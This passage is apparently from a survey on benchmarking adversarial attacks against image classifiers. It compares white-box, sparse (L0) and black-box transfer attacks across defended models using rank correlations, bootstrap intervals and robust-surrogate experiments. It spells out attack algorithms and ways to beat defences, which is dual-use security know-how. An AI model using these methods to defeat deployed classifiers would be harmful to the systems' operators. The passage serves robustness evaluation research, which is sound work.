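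CW's collapse on the confidence-calibrated model has a different explanation, because it affects only AdvLib's L∞ version. ART's version scores 61.7 on that model and AdvLib's L2 version scores 81.3, so the problem seems to be in one implementation or its default settings. By contrast, all three L∞ implementations of FAB score below 5 on k-Winners-Take-All. A tester who sees an attack collapse on one model should run a second implementation before drawing conclusions about the attack or the defence.

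### Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau (τ) measures how similar two rankings are. It takes every pair of attacks and checks whether the same one is ahead on both models. If C pairs keep their order and D pairs reverse it, then for n attacks

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

The value is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when they are exactly opposite, and near 0 when about as many pairs reverse as keep their order.

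Nine attacks make 36 pairs. Between the undefended model and k-Winners-Take-All, 25 pairs keep their order and 11 reverse. Five of the reversals occur because FAB falls from fourth place to last. In the other six, PDPGD overtakes BIM, FMN and PGD; CW overtakes FMN and DeepFool; and PGD overtakes FMN. Kendall's τ is therefore (25 − 11)/36 ≈ 0.39.

Ties need a small correction. On the 2023 model, Auto-PGD ties with FAB and PDPGD ties with CW, so neither pair has an order to compare. The version called tau-b replaces the denominator:

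$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(N-T_1)(N-T_2)}},$$

where N is the number of pairs and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of tied pairs on the two models. Between the undefended model and the 2023 model, 29 pairs keep their order and five reverse, which gives (29 − 5)/√(36 × 34) ≈ 0.69. The values for all ten pairs of models are:

| | Certified | Confidence-calibrated | k-Winners-Take-All | Adversarially trained, 2023 |
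|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Certified | | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Confidence-calibrated | | | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | | | | 0.29 |

Every comparison with k-Winners-Take-All gives a tau of 0.39 or less, and every other comparison gives at least 0.46. With only nine attacks, unrelated rankings would produce a tau of 0.39 or more about 9% of the time, and 0.17 or more about 31% of the time. The ranking on k-Winners-Take-All is therefore a poor guide to the ranking on other models. The ranking on the undefended model predicts the ranking on the 2023 model better than the ranking on any of the three older defences does, so a defended model isn't necessarily a better substitute for a recent one. But these comparisons use single models, and another certified or confidence-calibrated network could give a different value.

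Tau also depends on which attacks the tester includes. Without FAB, tau between the undefended model and k-Winners-Take-All rises from 0.39 to 0.57. Without DeepFool and CW, tau between the undefended and 2023 models falls from 0.69 to 0.59. Those two attacks are weaker than nearly all the others on both models, so including them adds many pairs that keep their order. Because a few very weak attacks can make a ranking look stable, a tester should compute tau for the attacks that someone might choose between.

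Another weakness is that tau counts a reversal of 0.3 points the same as one of 80 points. Four of the five reversals between the undefended and 2023 models involve attacks 0.3 to 0.7 points apart on the 2023 model. A tester can instead count only pairs at least one point apart on both models. Then one of 24 pairs reverses between the undefended and 2023 models (CW overtakes DeepFool), and four of 25 reverse between the undefended model and k-Winners-Take-All.

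None of those clear reversals involves either version of Auto-PGD. In these data, the strongest white-box attacks stay near the top from one model to the next, while the order in the middle of the table often changes. An attack's middle rank on earlier models is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a new one, but it doesn't show that the attack will fail.

### How the choice of models decides the winner

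The next table sets each attack's mean over the five models, which decides its place in AttackBench, beside its lowest score and its mean without k-Winners-Take-All. (The means come from rounded scores, so BIM's is 0.1 above the published figure.)

| Attack | Mean of five | Lowest | Mean without k-Winners-Take-All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted Auto-PGD | 97.6 | 94.7 | 98.3 |
| Auto-PGD | 97.5 | 93.2 | 98.6 |
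| BIM | 94.7 | 83.5 | 97.5 |
| PGD | 93.2 | 81.9 | 96.1 |
| PDPGD | 90.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| FMN | 90.4 | 80.0 | 92.7 |
| FAB | 78.3 | 0.6 | 97.8 |
| CW | 63.0 | 0.6 | 58.4 |
| DeepFool | 46.8 | 0.9 | 58.3 |

PGD averages 93.2 over all five models and FAB averages 78.3. Without the gradient-masking model, FAB averages 97.8 and PGD 96.1, and FAB moves from seventh place to third. FAB scores 0.8 to 2.5 points higher than PGD on each of the other four models, but its 81-point deficit on the gradient-masking model outweighs those leads in the five-model average.

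Which mean is more useful depends on the target. For a new defence that might mask its gradients, FAB's collapse is a good reason to prefer PGD. For an ordinary adversarially trained network, the scores on the 2023 model are the most relevant, and there FAB leads PGD by 98.4 to 95.9.

Even first place depends on which models are included. Targeted Auto-PGD leads Auto-PGD by only 0.1 points, and Auto-PGD takes the lead if any one of the undefended, k-Winners-Take-All or 2023 models is left out. With such a small difference, it makes more sense to call them tied.

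In the L2 results, ALMA, a minimum-distance attack, scores highest on the 2023 model (98.4) and ties for first on the undefended one. But it scores only 62.5 on the confidence-calibrated model and 37.6 on k-Winners-Take-All, which lowers its mean to 76.0 and keeps it out of the published top five. DDN, which leads the L2 ranking, comes fourth on the 2023 model with 96.6. A tester who used the published ranking to choose an L2 attack for a recent adversarially trained network would miss the attack that did best on the only such network in the zoo.

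### The L0 ranking and its missing test

For L0, the leader is the same on every model:

| Attack | Undefended | Certified | Confidence-calibrated | k-Winners-Take-All | Adversarially trained, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 97.2 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 96.7 | 99.8 |
| FMN (AdvLib) | 87.5 | 84.5 | 83.4 | 92.8 | 78.4 |
| VFGA | 66.9 | 94.3 | 74.2 | 87.5 | 78.2 |
| PGD-L0 | 51.0 | 86.9 | 42.6 | 91.0 | 61.8 |
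| PDPGD | 28.4 | 58.5 | 14.5 | 50.9 | 44.2 |

σ-zero leads by between 3.9 and 21.4 points, and PDPGD is always last. The three attacks in between still change places. Tau is 1 between the undefended and 2023 models but only 0.6 between the undefended and certified ones.

The difficulty with L0 is that the norm only counts changed values, so it gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth approximation,

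$$\hat{\ell}_0(\delta) = \sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001.$$

Changing one input value by 0.5 adds 0.996 to this sum, close to the 1 it would add to an exact count of changed values. A change of 0.01 adds 0.09, and no change adds 0. The attack minimises this sum together with a loss that falls to zero once the model's predicted label is wrong.

On its own, this approximation leaves many tiny changes spread over the picture, so after each step σ-zero sets every change smaller than a threshold to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3. It rises while the picture is misclassified, which removes more changes, and falls while the picture is still classified correctly. The attack keeps the misclassified picture with the fewest changed values.

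AttackBench's L0 comparison leaves out σ-zero's closest competitor, a version of the BB attack that starts from an already misclassified picture. In the σ-zero paper, this attack changed a median of 34 values on a CIFAR-10 network trained against L1 attacks, compared with 32 for σ-zero and 52 for FMN. The BB version took about 12 times as long as σ-zero. σ-zero's wide lead in AttackBench is therefore partly due to which attacks the benchmark includes.

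The σ-zero paper covers 18 models, including undefended networks and networks trained against L1, L2 or L∞ attacks. σ-zero came first among the minimum-distance attacks on every model in the main results. The paper reports that σ-zero also beat the fixed-budget attacks in 17 of 18 configurations. The exception was an L1-trained network, where Sparse-PGD, a white-box attack, succeeded on 84.64% of pictures with 50 changed values and σ-zero on 82.72%. Sparse-RS, a black-box attack, was also slightly ahead of σ-zero on one network for handwritten digits at the smallest budget, by 98.92% to 98.11%.

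None of the 18 models was trained against L0 attacks, and AttackBench has no such model either. Zhong and Liu (2024) trained networks this way in *Sparse-PGD*, and the order of attacks changed. They compared their own attack, sPGD, with Sparse-RS, which uses random search. The table below gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker may change 20 pixels, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. For sPGD, it gives the result for the stronger of two versions.

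| Network | Sparse-RS | sPGD |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against L1 Auto-PGD | 25.0% | 17.9% |
| Trained against L1 attacks with Fast-EG | 24.6% | 18.1% |
| Trained against PGD-L0 | 2.9% | 9.9% |
| Trained against PGD-L0, with TRADES | 4.9% | 27.3% |
| Trained against sPGD | 36.2% | 75.3% |
| Trained against sPGD, with TRADES | 61.8% | 81.7% |

TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances robustness against accuracy on clean images. sPGD is about seven points stronger than Sparse-RS on the two L1-trained networks but 7 to 39 points weaker on the four L0-trained ones. Two of those four were trained on examples generated by sPGD, which could explain part of their resistance to it. But Sparse-RS is also stronger on the two trained against PGD-L0, so training on sPGD examples can't be the whole explanation.

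Zhong and Liu attribute the reversal to gradient masking. After each step, sPGD must discard its changes to all but 20 pixels, so the actual move can differ greatly from the gradient step. Random search doesn't have this problem, but it needs many queries. On the networks without L0 training, sPGD was far ahead when both attacks had fewer than about 1,000 iterations, so this ranking depends on the query budget as well as the model.

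Two other white-box attacks also ranked differently on different networks. PGD-L0 was stronger than SAIF, which alternates between choosing pixels and changing their values, on all 11 CIFAR-10 networks without L0 training, but weaker on three of the four with it. SAIF also beat sPGD on an L0-trained network for a 100-class version of ImageNet, reducing accuracy to 69.0% compared with 77.8% for sPGD, although the paper says sPGD is always the best white-box attack.

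Neither paper tests σ-zero on an L0-trained network. σ-zero follows gradients, as sPGD does, so it could fail there too, but its smooth approximation and moving threshold could help it avoid the problem. A test would need to run σ-zero and Sparse-RS on the same L0-trained networks and count changes in the same unit. Zhong and Liu count pixels, while σ-zero's results are reported in single colour values, and changing 20 pixels can mean changing 60 values.

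A ranking can also depend on how the tester measures sparsity. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares L1 Auto-PGD with another attack, AFW. AFW's changes were sparser by the L0 count on most models, both normally and adversarially trained, but L1 Auto-PGD's changes were sparser by another measure.

### How to report the stability of a ranking

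The full table of scores by attack and model is the most useful thing to publish, because readers can drop the models that don't resemble theirs and recompute the ranking. If there is room for only two numbers per attack, they should be the mean and the lowest score, with the name of the model that produced the latter. PDPGD is fifth of the nine L∞ attacks by mean but third by lowest score, so it could suit a tester who needs an attack that rarely fails badly. The median is a poor substitute for the lowest score, because it can miss a large drop on one model. FAB's median is 97.7, just above targeted Auto-PGD's 97.6, despite FAB's much lower score on its worst model.

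A bootstrap shows how much a ranking depends on the particular test pictures. The tester draws a new set of the same size from the test pictures, with repeats allowed, recalculates every attack's score on that same set, and does this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences between two attacks' scores gives an interval for the gap. With AttackBench's score, the tester should keep the cap ε₀ fixed, because about 37% of random draws leave out the picture that sets it.

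For example, suppose that, against one model, attack A alone breaks 40 of 10,000 pictures, attack B alone breaks 20, and both attacks have the same result on the rest. A leads by 20 pictures, or 0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 35 pictures. The lead is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it applies only to that model.

The tester can check how much a ranking depends on the choice of models by resampling the models, with replacement, instead of the images. Five draws from the five models in AttackBench have a (4/5)⁵, or about 33%, chance of leaving out k-Winners-Take-All. FAB beats PGD when that model is left out, and PGD wins otherwise. The 95% interval for PGD's lead runs from about −2 to +48 points, which is too wide to support the claim that PGD is generally better. If several models belong to one family, the tester should resample whole families.

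Attacks that score within one point of each other are best reported as tied, even when the bootstrap interval excludes zero, because small changes to the set-up can shift scores by more than a point. When Cinà and colleagues used one picture per batch, PDPGD scored 94.6 instead of 90.8 and overtook PGD, which scored 93.6. Auto-PGD also moved 0.8 points ahead of its targeted version.

The tester should use the one-point rule to compare pairs of attacks, not to sort attacks into groups. On the undefended model, targeted Auto-PGD is within a point of Auto-PGD, and Auto-PGD is within a point of BIM, but targeted Auto-PGD is 1.1 points ahead of BIM.

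## Testing black-box attacks on recent robust models

A black-box attacker cannot access the target's gradients, but can craft examples on a surrogate model, query the target with altered images and use its outputs, or combine the two. The ranking of such attacks therefore depends on the surrogate as well as the target, and either model may be robust when an attack was developed on undefended networks.

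### How the main attacks work

Most transfer attacks modify PGD so that the perturbation fits the surrogate less closely. MI-FGSM adds momentum, accumulating a running total of past gradients and following its sign:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L}{\|\nabla_x L\|_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(g_{t+1})\big).$$

With the usual μ = 1, old gradients count as much as new ones. Suppose the rescaled gradient for one colour value is +3, then +2, then −1. PGD would lower the value on the third step, but MI-FGSM adds the three gradients to get +4 and keeps raising it. VMI-FGSM uses gradients from nearby points to steady the direction further, and VNI-FGSM does the same after a look-ahead step.

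Other attacks transform the picture before computing the gradient. DI-FGSM randomly shrinks and pads it, and Admix blends in a little of another picture. TI-FGSM blurs the gradient to imitate small shifts of the picture. UAP instead computes one perturbation and adds it to every picture.

A third group of attacks varies the surrogate. Ghost randomly rescales the surrogate's skip connections at each step, so each step uses a slightly different network. LGV (Large Geometric Vicinity) trains the surrogate for a few more epochs at a high learning rate, saves copies during this training and attacks those copies.

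Square Attack, the score-based random search from AutoAttack, changes square patches of the image and needs no surrogate. SignFlip uses only the target's final label. BASES and TREMBA are hybrids that use both surrogates and queries to the target. BASES attacks a weighted ensemble of surrogates and adjusts the weights based on the target's outputs. TREMBA first trains a generator of perturbations on its surrogates, then searches the generator's small input space by querying the target.

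These methods differ greatly in how many model calls they need. With the settings that Djilani and colleagues used in RobustBlack, MI-FGSM needs 10 calls per picture, VMI-FGSM 60, Admix 150, BASES about 2,000 and TREMBA about 4,000. Square and SignFlip could send the target up to 1,000 queries. The results below therefore compare attacks at their usual settings, not with equal numbers of calls or queries.

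### The conditions of earlier tests

Papers on transfer attacks have long used easier conditions than RobustBench. Djilani and colleagues list ten theories of why adversarial examples transfer, and the hardest test used to support each. Five of those tests had undefended targets, three used a network trained on single-step FGSM examples, and only two used one trained on PGD examples.

Many papers also allow ε = 16/255 on ImageNet, four times RobustBench's budget. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) still used that budget in its review of more than a hundred transfer attacks. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced an earlier benchmark, TA-Bench, which set ε = 8/255 and used each of ten ordinary networks in turn as surrogate and as target.

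Some earlier work tested black-box attacks on defended models. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2021) ran 12 attacks on defended convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) is the largest comparison, with 29 query-based and 30 transfer-based attacks and 14,950 evaluations on CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet. It includes adversarially trained models, but RobustBlack added the stronger defences from RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard.

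### From an undefended to a robust ResNet-50

RobustBlack's first experiment varies only the target's training. Djilani and colleagues attacked an undefended ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, using the same 5,000 ImageNet images as RobustBench and ε = 4/255. All the surrogates were undefended. An attack succeeds on an image if it changes the target's label, so an image the target already misclassified doesn't automatically count as a success.

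The table gives success rates for the eleven attacks that have scores on both networks. The paper has two sets of scores for the robust network, from its first and second experiments.

| Attack | Undefended ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50, first experiment | Robust ResNet-50, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | 90.11% | 1.33% | 2.92% |
| TREMBA | 89.56% | 3.56% | 3.56% |
| BASES | 81.08% | 2.83% | 2.83% |
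| Admix | 77.90% | 2.54% | 2.68% |
| DI-FGSM | 71.31% | 1.94% | 2.20% |
| VNI-FGSM | 68.00% | 1.85% | 1.72% |
| VMI-FGSM | 66.79% | 1.66% | 1.89% |
| Ghost | 64.53% | 1.68% | 1.69% |
| MI-FGSM | 57.77% | 1.53% | 1.68% |
| TI-FGSM | 43.59% | 2.30% | 2.81% |
| UAP | 8.89% | 0.98% | 1.02% |

The robust network is still quite vulnerable, since AutoAttack, with full access, succeeds on 43.84% of the images. Square also does much better than the transfer attacks, succeeding on about 16%. It searches on the target directly, so its success doesn't depend on how closely the target resembles a surrogate.

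The paper reports a success rate of about 79% for Square under two different conditions. In one passage, 79.04% is the rate before the fall to 16.06% on the robust network. In another, Square reaches 79% when ε is raised to 16/255 and the number of queries is doubled. No table shows which is right, so the size of Square's fall is uncertain.

More computation barely helped at 4/255. With four times the usual computation, BASES succeeded on 2.56% of images and TREMBA on 5.24%. At 16/255, taking 50 steps instead of 10 raised the success rate of MI-FGSM from 10.5% to 12.7% and that of LGV from 15.2% to 16.4%. Doubling the queries raised BASES from 13.8% to 14.1% and TREMBA from 32.7% to 37.8%. Djilani and colleagues call the effect of more queries negligible, which fits BASES better than TREMBA.

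A larger ε makes much more difference. TREMBA's success rate on the robust network rises from 3.6% at 4/255 to 9.5% at 8/255 and 32.7% at 16/255, while LGV's rises from 1.3% to 5.3% and 15.2%. A paper that tests only at 16/255 can therefore report substantial success rates against a defence that stops nearly all attacks at the standard budget.

### Does the ranking hold?

The eleven attacks form 55 pairs. Between the undefended network and the first set of robust scores, 40 pairs keep their order and 15 reverse, so Kendall's tau is (40 − 15)/55 ≈ 0.45. With the second set, 47 keep their order and eight reverse, so tau is 0.71. Most of the difference comes from LGV, which ranks tenth in the first set and second in the other.

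The two experiments almost certainly used the same target, because BASES and TREMBA, which use their own surrogates, have identical scores in both. The surrogate for the other attacks probably changed, because the second experiment includes SGM, an attack that favours gradients through skip connections, and SGM's code could not use the first experiment's WideResNet-50-2 surrogate. Repeating runs with different random seeds does not measure how much scores depend on the surrogate. LGV's scores have a standard deviation of 0.01 points within each experiment but differ by 1.6 points between the two.

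The undefended result for Admix is also inconsistent, since another table gives 99.95% instead of 77.90%. Using the higher figure would rank Admix first and lower the two values of tau to 0.42 and 0.60.

**The floor effect.** When nearly every attack fails, the scores crowd together just above zero and their order depends on a handful of pictures. For a success rate p measured on n pictures, the standard error is

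$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{5000}} \approx 0.002,$$

or about 0.2 percentage points at 2% success. DI-FGSM leads MI-FGSM by 13.5 points on the undefended network, which is 677 pictures. On the robust one it leads by 0.41 points, or about 20 pictures. Ghost's lead over VMI-FGSM there is a single picture.

If the errors were independent, two attacks scoring near 2% would have to differ by more than half a percentage point for the gap to be clearly larger than chance. In the first set of robust scores, 18 of the 55 pairs differ by less than that, including six of the 15 reversals. Because all the attacks were tested on the same images, a paired comparison could distinguish some of these pairs, but it would need the results for each image.

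Running all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures would cut the standard error to about 0.06 points. A tester can also repeat the comparison at a larger ε, where the scores spread out. The rank correlation (tau) between the two networks is 0.73 at 8/255 and 0.67 at 16/255. On the undefended network, however, LGV, BASES and TREMBA all succeed on more than 99.5% of pictures at the larger ε, which is too close to 100% to tell them apart.

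One reversal persists at every budget. TI-FGSM always ranks tenth on the undefended network, but at 16/255 it ranks second on the robust one and accounts for eight of the nine reversals. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern on other defences. Against DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to clean each picture before classifying it, TI-FGSM succeeded on 32.3% of pictures and DI-FGSM on 19.9%, although DI-FGSM was stronger on all eight of their undefended networks.

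### The nine robust models

In the second experiment, Djilani and colleagues attacked the nine RobustBench models described earlier, again with undefended surrogates and ε = 4/255. These are some of the success rates in per cent. A dash marks a rate that the paper gives only in a chart.

| Target | AutoAttack | MI-FGSM | LGV | BASES | TREMBA | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 50.53 | 1.28 | 2.27 | 2.36 | 4.06 | 20.58 |
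| Salman and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 43.84 | 1.68 | 2.92 | 2.83 | 3.56 | 16.05 |
| Salman and colleagues, WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87 | 1.34 | 2.58 | 2.35 | 3.22 | 15.09 |
| Singh and colleagues, ViT-S with ConvStem | 34.76 | 0.89 | 1.53 | 1.55 | 1.54 | – |
| Liu and colleagues, ConvNeXt-B | 28.01 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 1.38 | 1.34 | 8.90 |
| Liu and colleagues, Swin-B | 27.14 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.14 | 8.71 |
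| Liu and colleagues, ConvNeXt-L | 25.95 | 0.49 | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.47 | 8.56 |
| Liu and colleagues, Swin-L | 25.98 | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.26 | 1.25 | 8.65 |
| Bai and colleagues, ConvNeXtV2-L plus Swin-L | 25.48 | 2.03 | 2.57 | 4.77 | 2.94 | – |

Models that resist AutoAttack better usually resist black-box attacks better too, so training against white-box attacks also improves black-box robustness. Making the network larger makes less difference on its own. Among the three networks by Salman and colleagues, the larger ones are harder to fool with Square, TREMBA and SignFlip, but not with the pure transfer attacks. The four networks by Liu and colleagues, which also used pretraining and heavy augmentation, are harder to fool with every attack in the table.

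The order of the attacks is fairly stable across robust models. For the eleven attacks, tau between the robust ResNet-50 in this experiment and the Swin-L is 0.78, although most success rates on the Swin-L are around 1% or lower. Between the undefended ResNet-50 and the Swin-L, tau is 0.56. A robust network from 2020 therefore predicted the order of attacks on a recent one better than an undefended network did, as long as the surrogates were undefended.

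### Robust and undefended surrogates

Attackers can download robust models as easily as testers can, so the third experiment gave the attacks a robust surrogate. Most attacks used two versions of a WideResNet-101-2, one undefended and one adversarially trained. For BASES and TREMBA, Djilani and colleagues added a robust Swin-B to the surrogates. The table gives success rates at 4/255.

| Attack | Undefended ResNet-50: undefended surrogate | Undefended ResNet-50: robust surrogate | Robust Swin-L: undefended surrogate | Robust Swin-L: robust surrogate |
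|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 51.62% | 15.96% | 0.51% | 8.94% |
| DI-FGSM | 65.95% | 15.28% | 0.88% | 8.72% |
| TI-FGSM | 41.50% | 8.48% | 1.22% | 6.78% |
| Ghost | 49.36% | 17.95% | 0.53% | 8.16% |
| LGV | 87.39% | 81.34% | 1.10% | 1.57% |
| BASES | 81.08% | 17.94% | 1.26% | 12.55% |
| TREMBA | 89.56% | 67.54% | 1.25% | 4.40% |

Using the robust surrogate lowered the eleven attacks' scores by 35 points on average against the undefended target, but raised them by about 6.5 points against the four robust targets in this experiment. Scores of 8% to 13% on the Swin-L are still low compared with AutoAttack's 26%, but they show that part of the apparent failure of transfer attacks came from the choice of surrogate.

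The choice of surrogate also changes how the attacks rank. Against the Swin-L, the rankings with undefended and robust surrogates are almost uncorrelated (tau = −0.04). With robust surrogates, MI-FGSM rises from tenth to third, while TREMBA falls from second to ninth and LGV from fourth to tenth. The floor effect makes the ranking with undefended surrogates less reliable, but it can't explain why MI-FGSM's success rate with robust surrogates is more than five times LGV's.

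**Gradient alignment.** A transferred example works if the direction that raises the surrogate's loss also raises the target's. For a small step of length ε along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss $L_T$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_T \approx \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L_T\|\,\cos\theta,$$

where θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. If the gradients are at right angles, cos θ is 0 and the step achieves nothing on the target. Djilani and colleagues measured this cosine for each pair of surrogate and target on 1,000 pictures. Robust targets aligned better with robust surrogates than with undefended ones, even when the architectures and sizes were very different. This is evidence for the explanation but not proof, because the two kinds of network differ in more than their gradients.

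LGV's additional training uses ordinary images, and this destroyed the surrogate's robustness. The ten saved copies that Djilani and colleagues tested had 0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with an average of 51.54% for ten Ghost variants of the same network. Starting from a robust model therefore hardly changed LGV's results, which still look like those of an attack with an undefended surrogate. A tester who gives an attack a robust surrogate should measure the surrogate's robustness again after any such preparation.

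BlackboxBench also found that examples transfer better when the surrogate and target have the same kind of training. However, robust surrogates aren't always worse than undefended ones against undefended targets. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 architectures and tested transfer between a selection of them and their undefended versions. Robust surrogates produced stronger attacks against both kinds of target. Robust targets averaged 13.16% accuracy on examples from robust surrogates, compared with 48.09% on examples from undefended ones.

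*The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) also found an advantage for robust surrogates against four undefended targets. The next table lists these results with those from RobustBlack and TA-Bench. It shows the share of adversarial images that undefended targets misclassify, except for the RobustBlack figures, which are based on changed labels.

| Study and attack | ε | Undefended surrogate | Robust surrogate |
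|---|---|---|---|
| Djilani and colleagues, MI-FGSM | 4/255 | 51.6% | 16.0% |
| Li and colleagues, plain iterative attack | 8/255 | 12.2% | 52.5% |
| Li and colleagues, with transformed inputs | 8/255 | 64.3% | 57.0% |
| Jiang and Chen, MI-FGSM | 16/255 | 44.0% | 76.0% |
| Jiang and Chen, DI-FGSM | 16/255 | 58.6% | 65.7% |
| Awad and colleagues, an attack with averaged gradients | 16/255 | 67.1% | 73.4% |

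One plausible reason for the disagreement is the budget, which is smallest in RobustBlack. Another is the degree of robustness. The robust surrogate in TA-Bench follows a recommendation to use only a little adversarial training, while Djilani and colleagues describe their models as extremely robust. In Jiang and Chen's results, too, a surrogate trained at a small budget did better than a standard robust one (82.1% against 76.0%). A third difference is that RobustBlack's undefended surrogate belongs to the same broad family as its target, while Jiang and Chen deliberately chose surrogates and targets from different families. An experiment that varied only ε would show how much of the disagreement comes from the budget.

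For defended targets, whether the surrogate is robust seems to matter more than how robust it is. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under AutoAttack and used models from each tenth of the list as surrogates against the other defended models. For the nine attacks tested, the surrogate's rank was not a significant factor in how well its examples transferred.

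**Input transformations.** In another reversal in the table, DI-FGSM's random resizing added 14.6 points with the undefended surrogate in Jiang and Chen's test but subtracted 10.3 with the robust one. They tentatively suggest that resizing shifts the gradient away from its true direction on every surrogate, but also averages out noise. This would help overall on an undefended network, whose gradient has a lot of noise, but not on a robust one, whose gradient has little. On CIFAR-100, the effect nearly disappeared.

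TA-Bench's results fit the same pattern. Adding several transformations raised attack success from 12.2% to 64.3% with an undefended ResNet-50 as surrogate, but only from 52.5% to 57.0% with the slightly robust one. RobustBlack's results are mixed. With the robust surrogate, DI-FGSM did slightly worse than MI-FGSM on the Swin-L, slightly better on the ConvNeXt-L and 1.4 points better on the robust ResNet-18. A tester with a robust surrogate should therefore run each attack with and without the transformations, because always using them can make the target look more robust than it is.

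### A defence that mixes two networks

The mixture by Bai and colleagues, in which only the Swin-L is robust, ranked second on RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard when Djilani and colleagues tested it. AutoAttack fooled it less often than it fooled any of the other eight models. But the mixture resisted transfer attacks much less well than its peers. BASES fooled it on 4.77% of pictures, nearly four times the rate for the best single Swin-L. Against MI-FGSM, DI-FGSM, Ghost and BASES, it was weaker even than the ResNet-18 by Salman and colleagues, which was the least robust of the nine under AutoAttack.

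Djilani and colleagues suspect the undefended half. Undefended surrogates resemble it, so their examples can mislead that part of the mixture. Their results with robust surrogates support this:

| Attack | Surrogate | Mixture | Swin-L | ConvNeXt-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Undefended | 2.00% | 0.51% | 0.60% |
| MI-FGSM | Robust | 7.59% | 8.94% | 9.67% |
| BASES | Undefended | 4.77% | 1.26% | 1.16% |
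| BASES | Robust added | 11.77% | 12.55% | 12.02% |
| LGV | Robust at first | 4.90% | 1.57% | 1.60% |

With robust surrogates, the mixture resists MI-FGSM, BASES and six of the other nine attacks better than either single network does. It remains the weakest of the three against LGV, whose surrogate loses its robustness during preparation. The mixture's weakness is therefore specific to undefended surrogates. BASES with a robust surrogate is the strongest of these transfer-based attacks on all three targets, so an attacker with a free choice would use it, and the mixture is no easier to fool with it than the others are.

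According to Djilani and colleagues, a follow-up to *Beware the Black-Box* suggested that ensembles can improve robustness when attackers have no access to the gradients. RobustBlack shows that the improvement depends on whether the attacker's surrogate resembles a model in the ensemble.

### Do newer attacks beat older ones?

Papers on new transfer attacks often compare them with weak versions of older ones. Li and colleagues examined three methods, VT (the variance tuning in VMI-FGSM), IR and TAIG, that average gradients over several altered copies of the image at each step. VT computes 20 gradients per step. When Li and colleagues gave simple baselines the same alterations and the same number of backward passes, the baselines were stronger than all three methods. The benefit thus seems to come from averaging over altered images rather than from the more elaborate idea behind each method.

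They also searched for the best combination of existing tricks. The best one adds noise, drops patches of the perturbation, resizes and shifts the image, and uses a form of momentum. It reduced the ten networks' average accuracy to 42.42%, compared with 91.58% under a plain iterative attack. Adding Admix weakened the combination, raising average accuracy to 44.11%, although Admix is one of the stronger attacks when used alone.

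This better starting point changed the order of the newer methods. Here are four ways of preparing a ResNet-50 surrogate, with the average success rate on the other nine networks:

| Preparation of the surrogate | With a plain iterative attack | With the best combination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2% | 64.3% |
| RFA, a little adversarial training | 52.5% | 57.0% |
| DRA, fine-tuning to align gradients with the data distribution | 51.5% | 48.9% |
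| MoreBayesian, sampling many versions of the network | 36.6% | 72.9% |
| LGV | 25.2% | 68.2% |

With the plain attack, all four preparation methods improve on the unprepared surrogate, and RFA does best. With the stronger attack, RFA and DRA do worse than the unprepared surrogate. The rank correlation (tau) between the rankings under the two attacks is −0.2. Both attacks were tested on the same targets, so a transfer ranking can change this much even when the defences stay the same.

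The 2026 review by Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion at 16/255. Of the 21 gradient-based attacks it lists after VMI-FGSM, which dates from 2021, ten have a lower average success rate. The best newer attacks do much better, with MEF averaging 77.5% compared with 52.7% for VMI-FGSM. Every attack took ten steps, but a step can require one gradient or dozens, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain comes from extra computation. Wang and colleagues advise researchers to report how much computation an attack uses. They also recommend saving the altered pictures as ordinary image files before testing them, because many papers test unrounded pixel values that such files can't store.

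On the one adversarially trained target, the weakest attacks already score about 39%, and most of the rest stay below 50%. The formula counts every misclassified picture as a success, including those the target got wrong before the attack, so much of the 39% is probably ordinary error. This is another floor effect, with the floor at 39% instead of zero. MEF's lead of 25 points over VMI-FGSM shrinks to 5.7 points on this target, and three other gradient-based attacks score higher than MEF. With 1,000 pictures, the standard error of each score is about 1.5 points.

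Two attacks still did much better than MI-FGSM, which reached 40.6%. OPS, which averages over many random transformations and perturbations, reached 60.9%, and DRA reached 70.8%. By contrast, DRA did poorly in TA-Bench's stronger set-up, where the targets were undefended. RobustBlack includes neither attack, so it is unclear whether either would exceed the 1% to 13% that transfer attacks achieved on the robust Swin-L at 4/255.

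## Finding out whether a defence is fitted to the standard attack

Designers can fit a defence to the attack used to test it. AutoAttack has kept the same four components since 2020 and its code is public, so anyone can run it during development and keep the changes that raise the model's score. Some of those changes make AutoAttack fail without making the model more robust.

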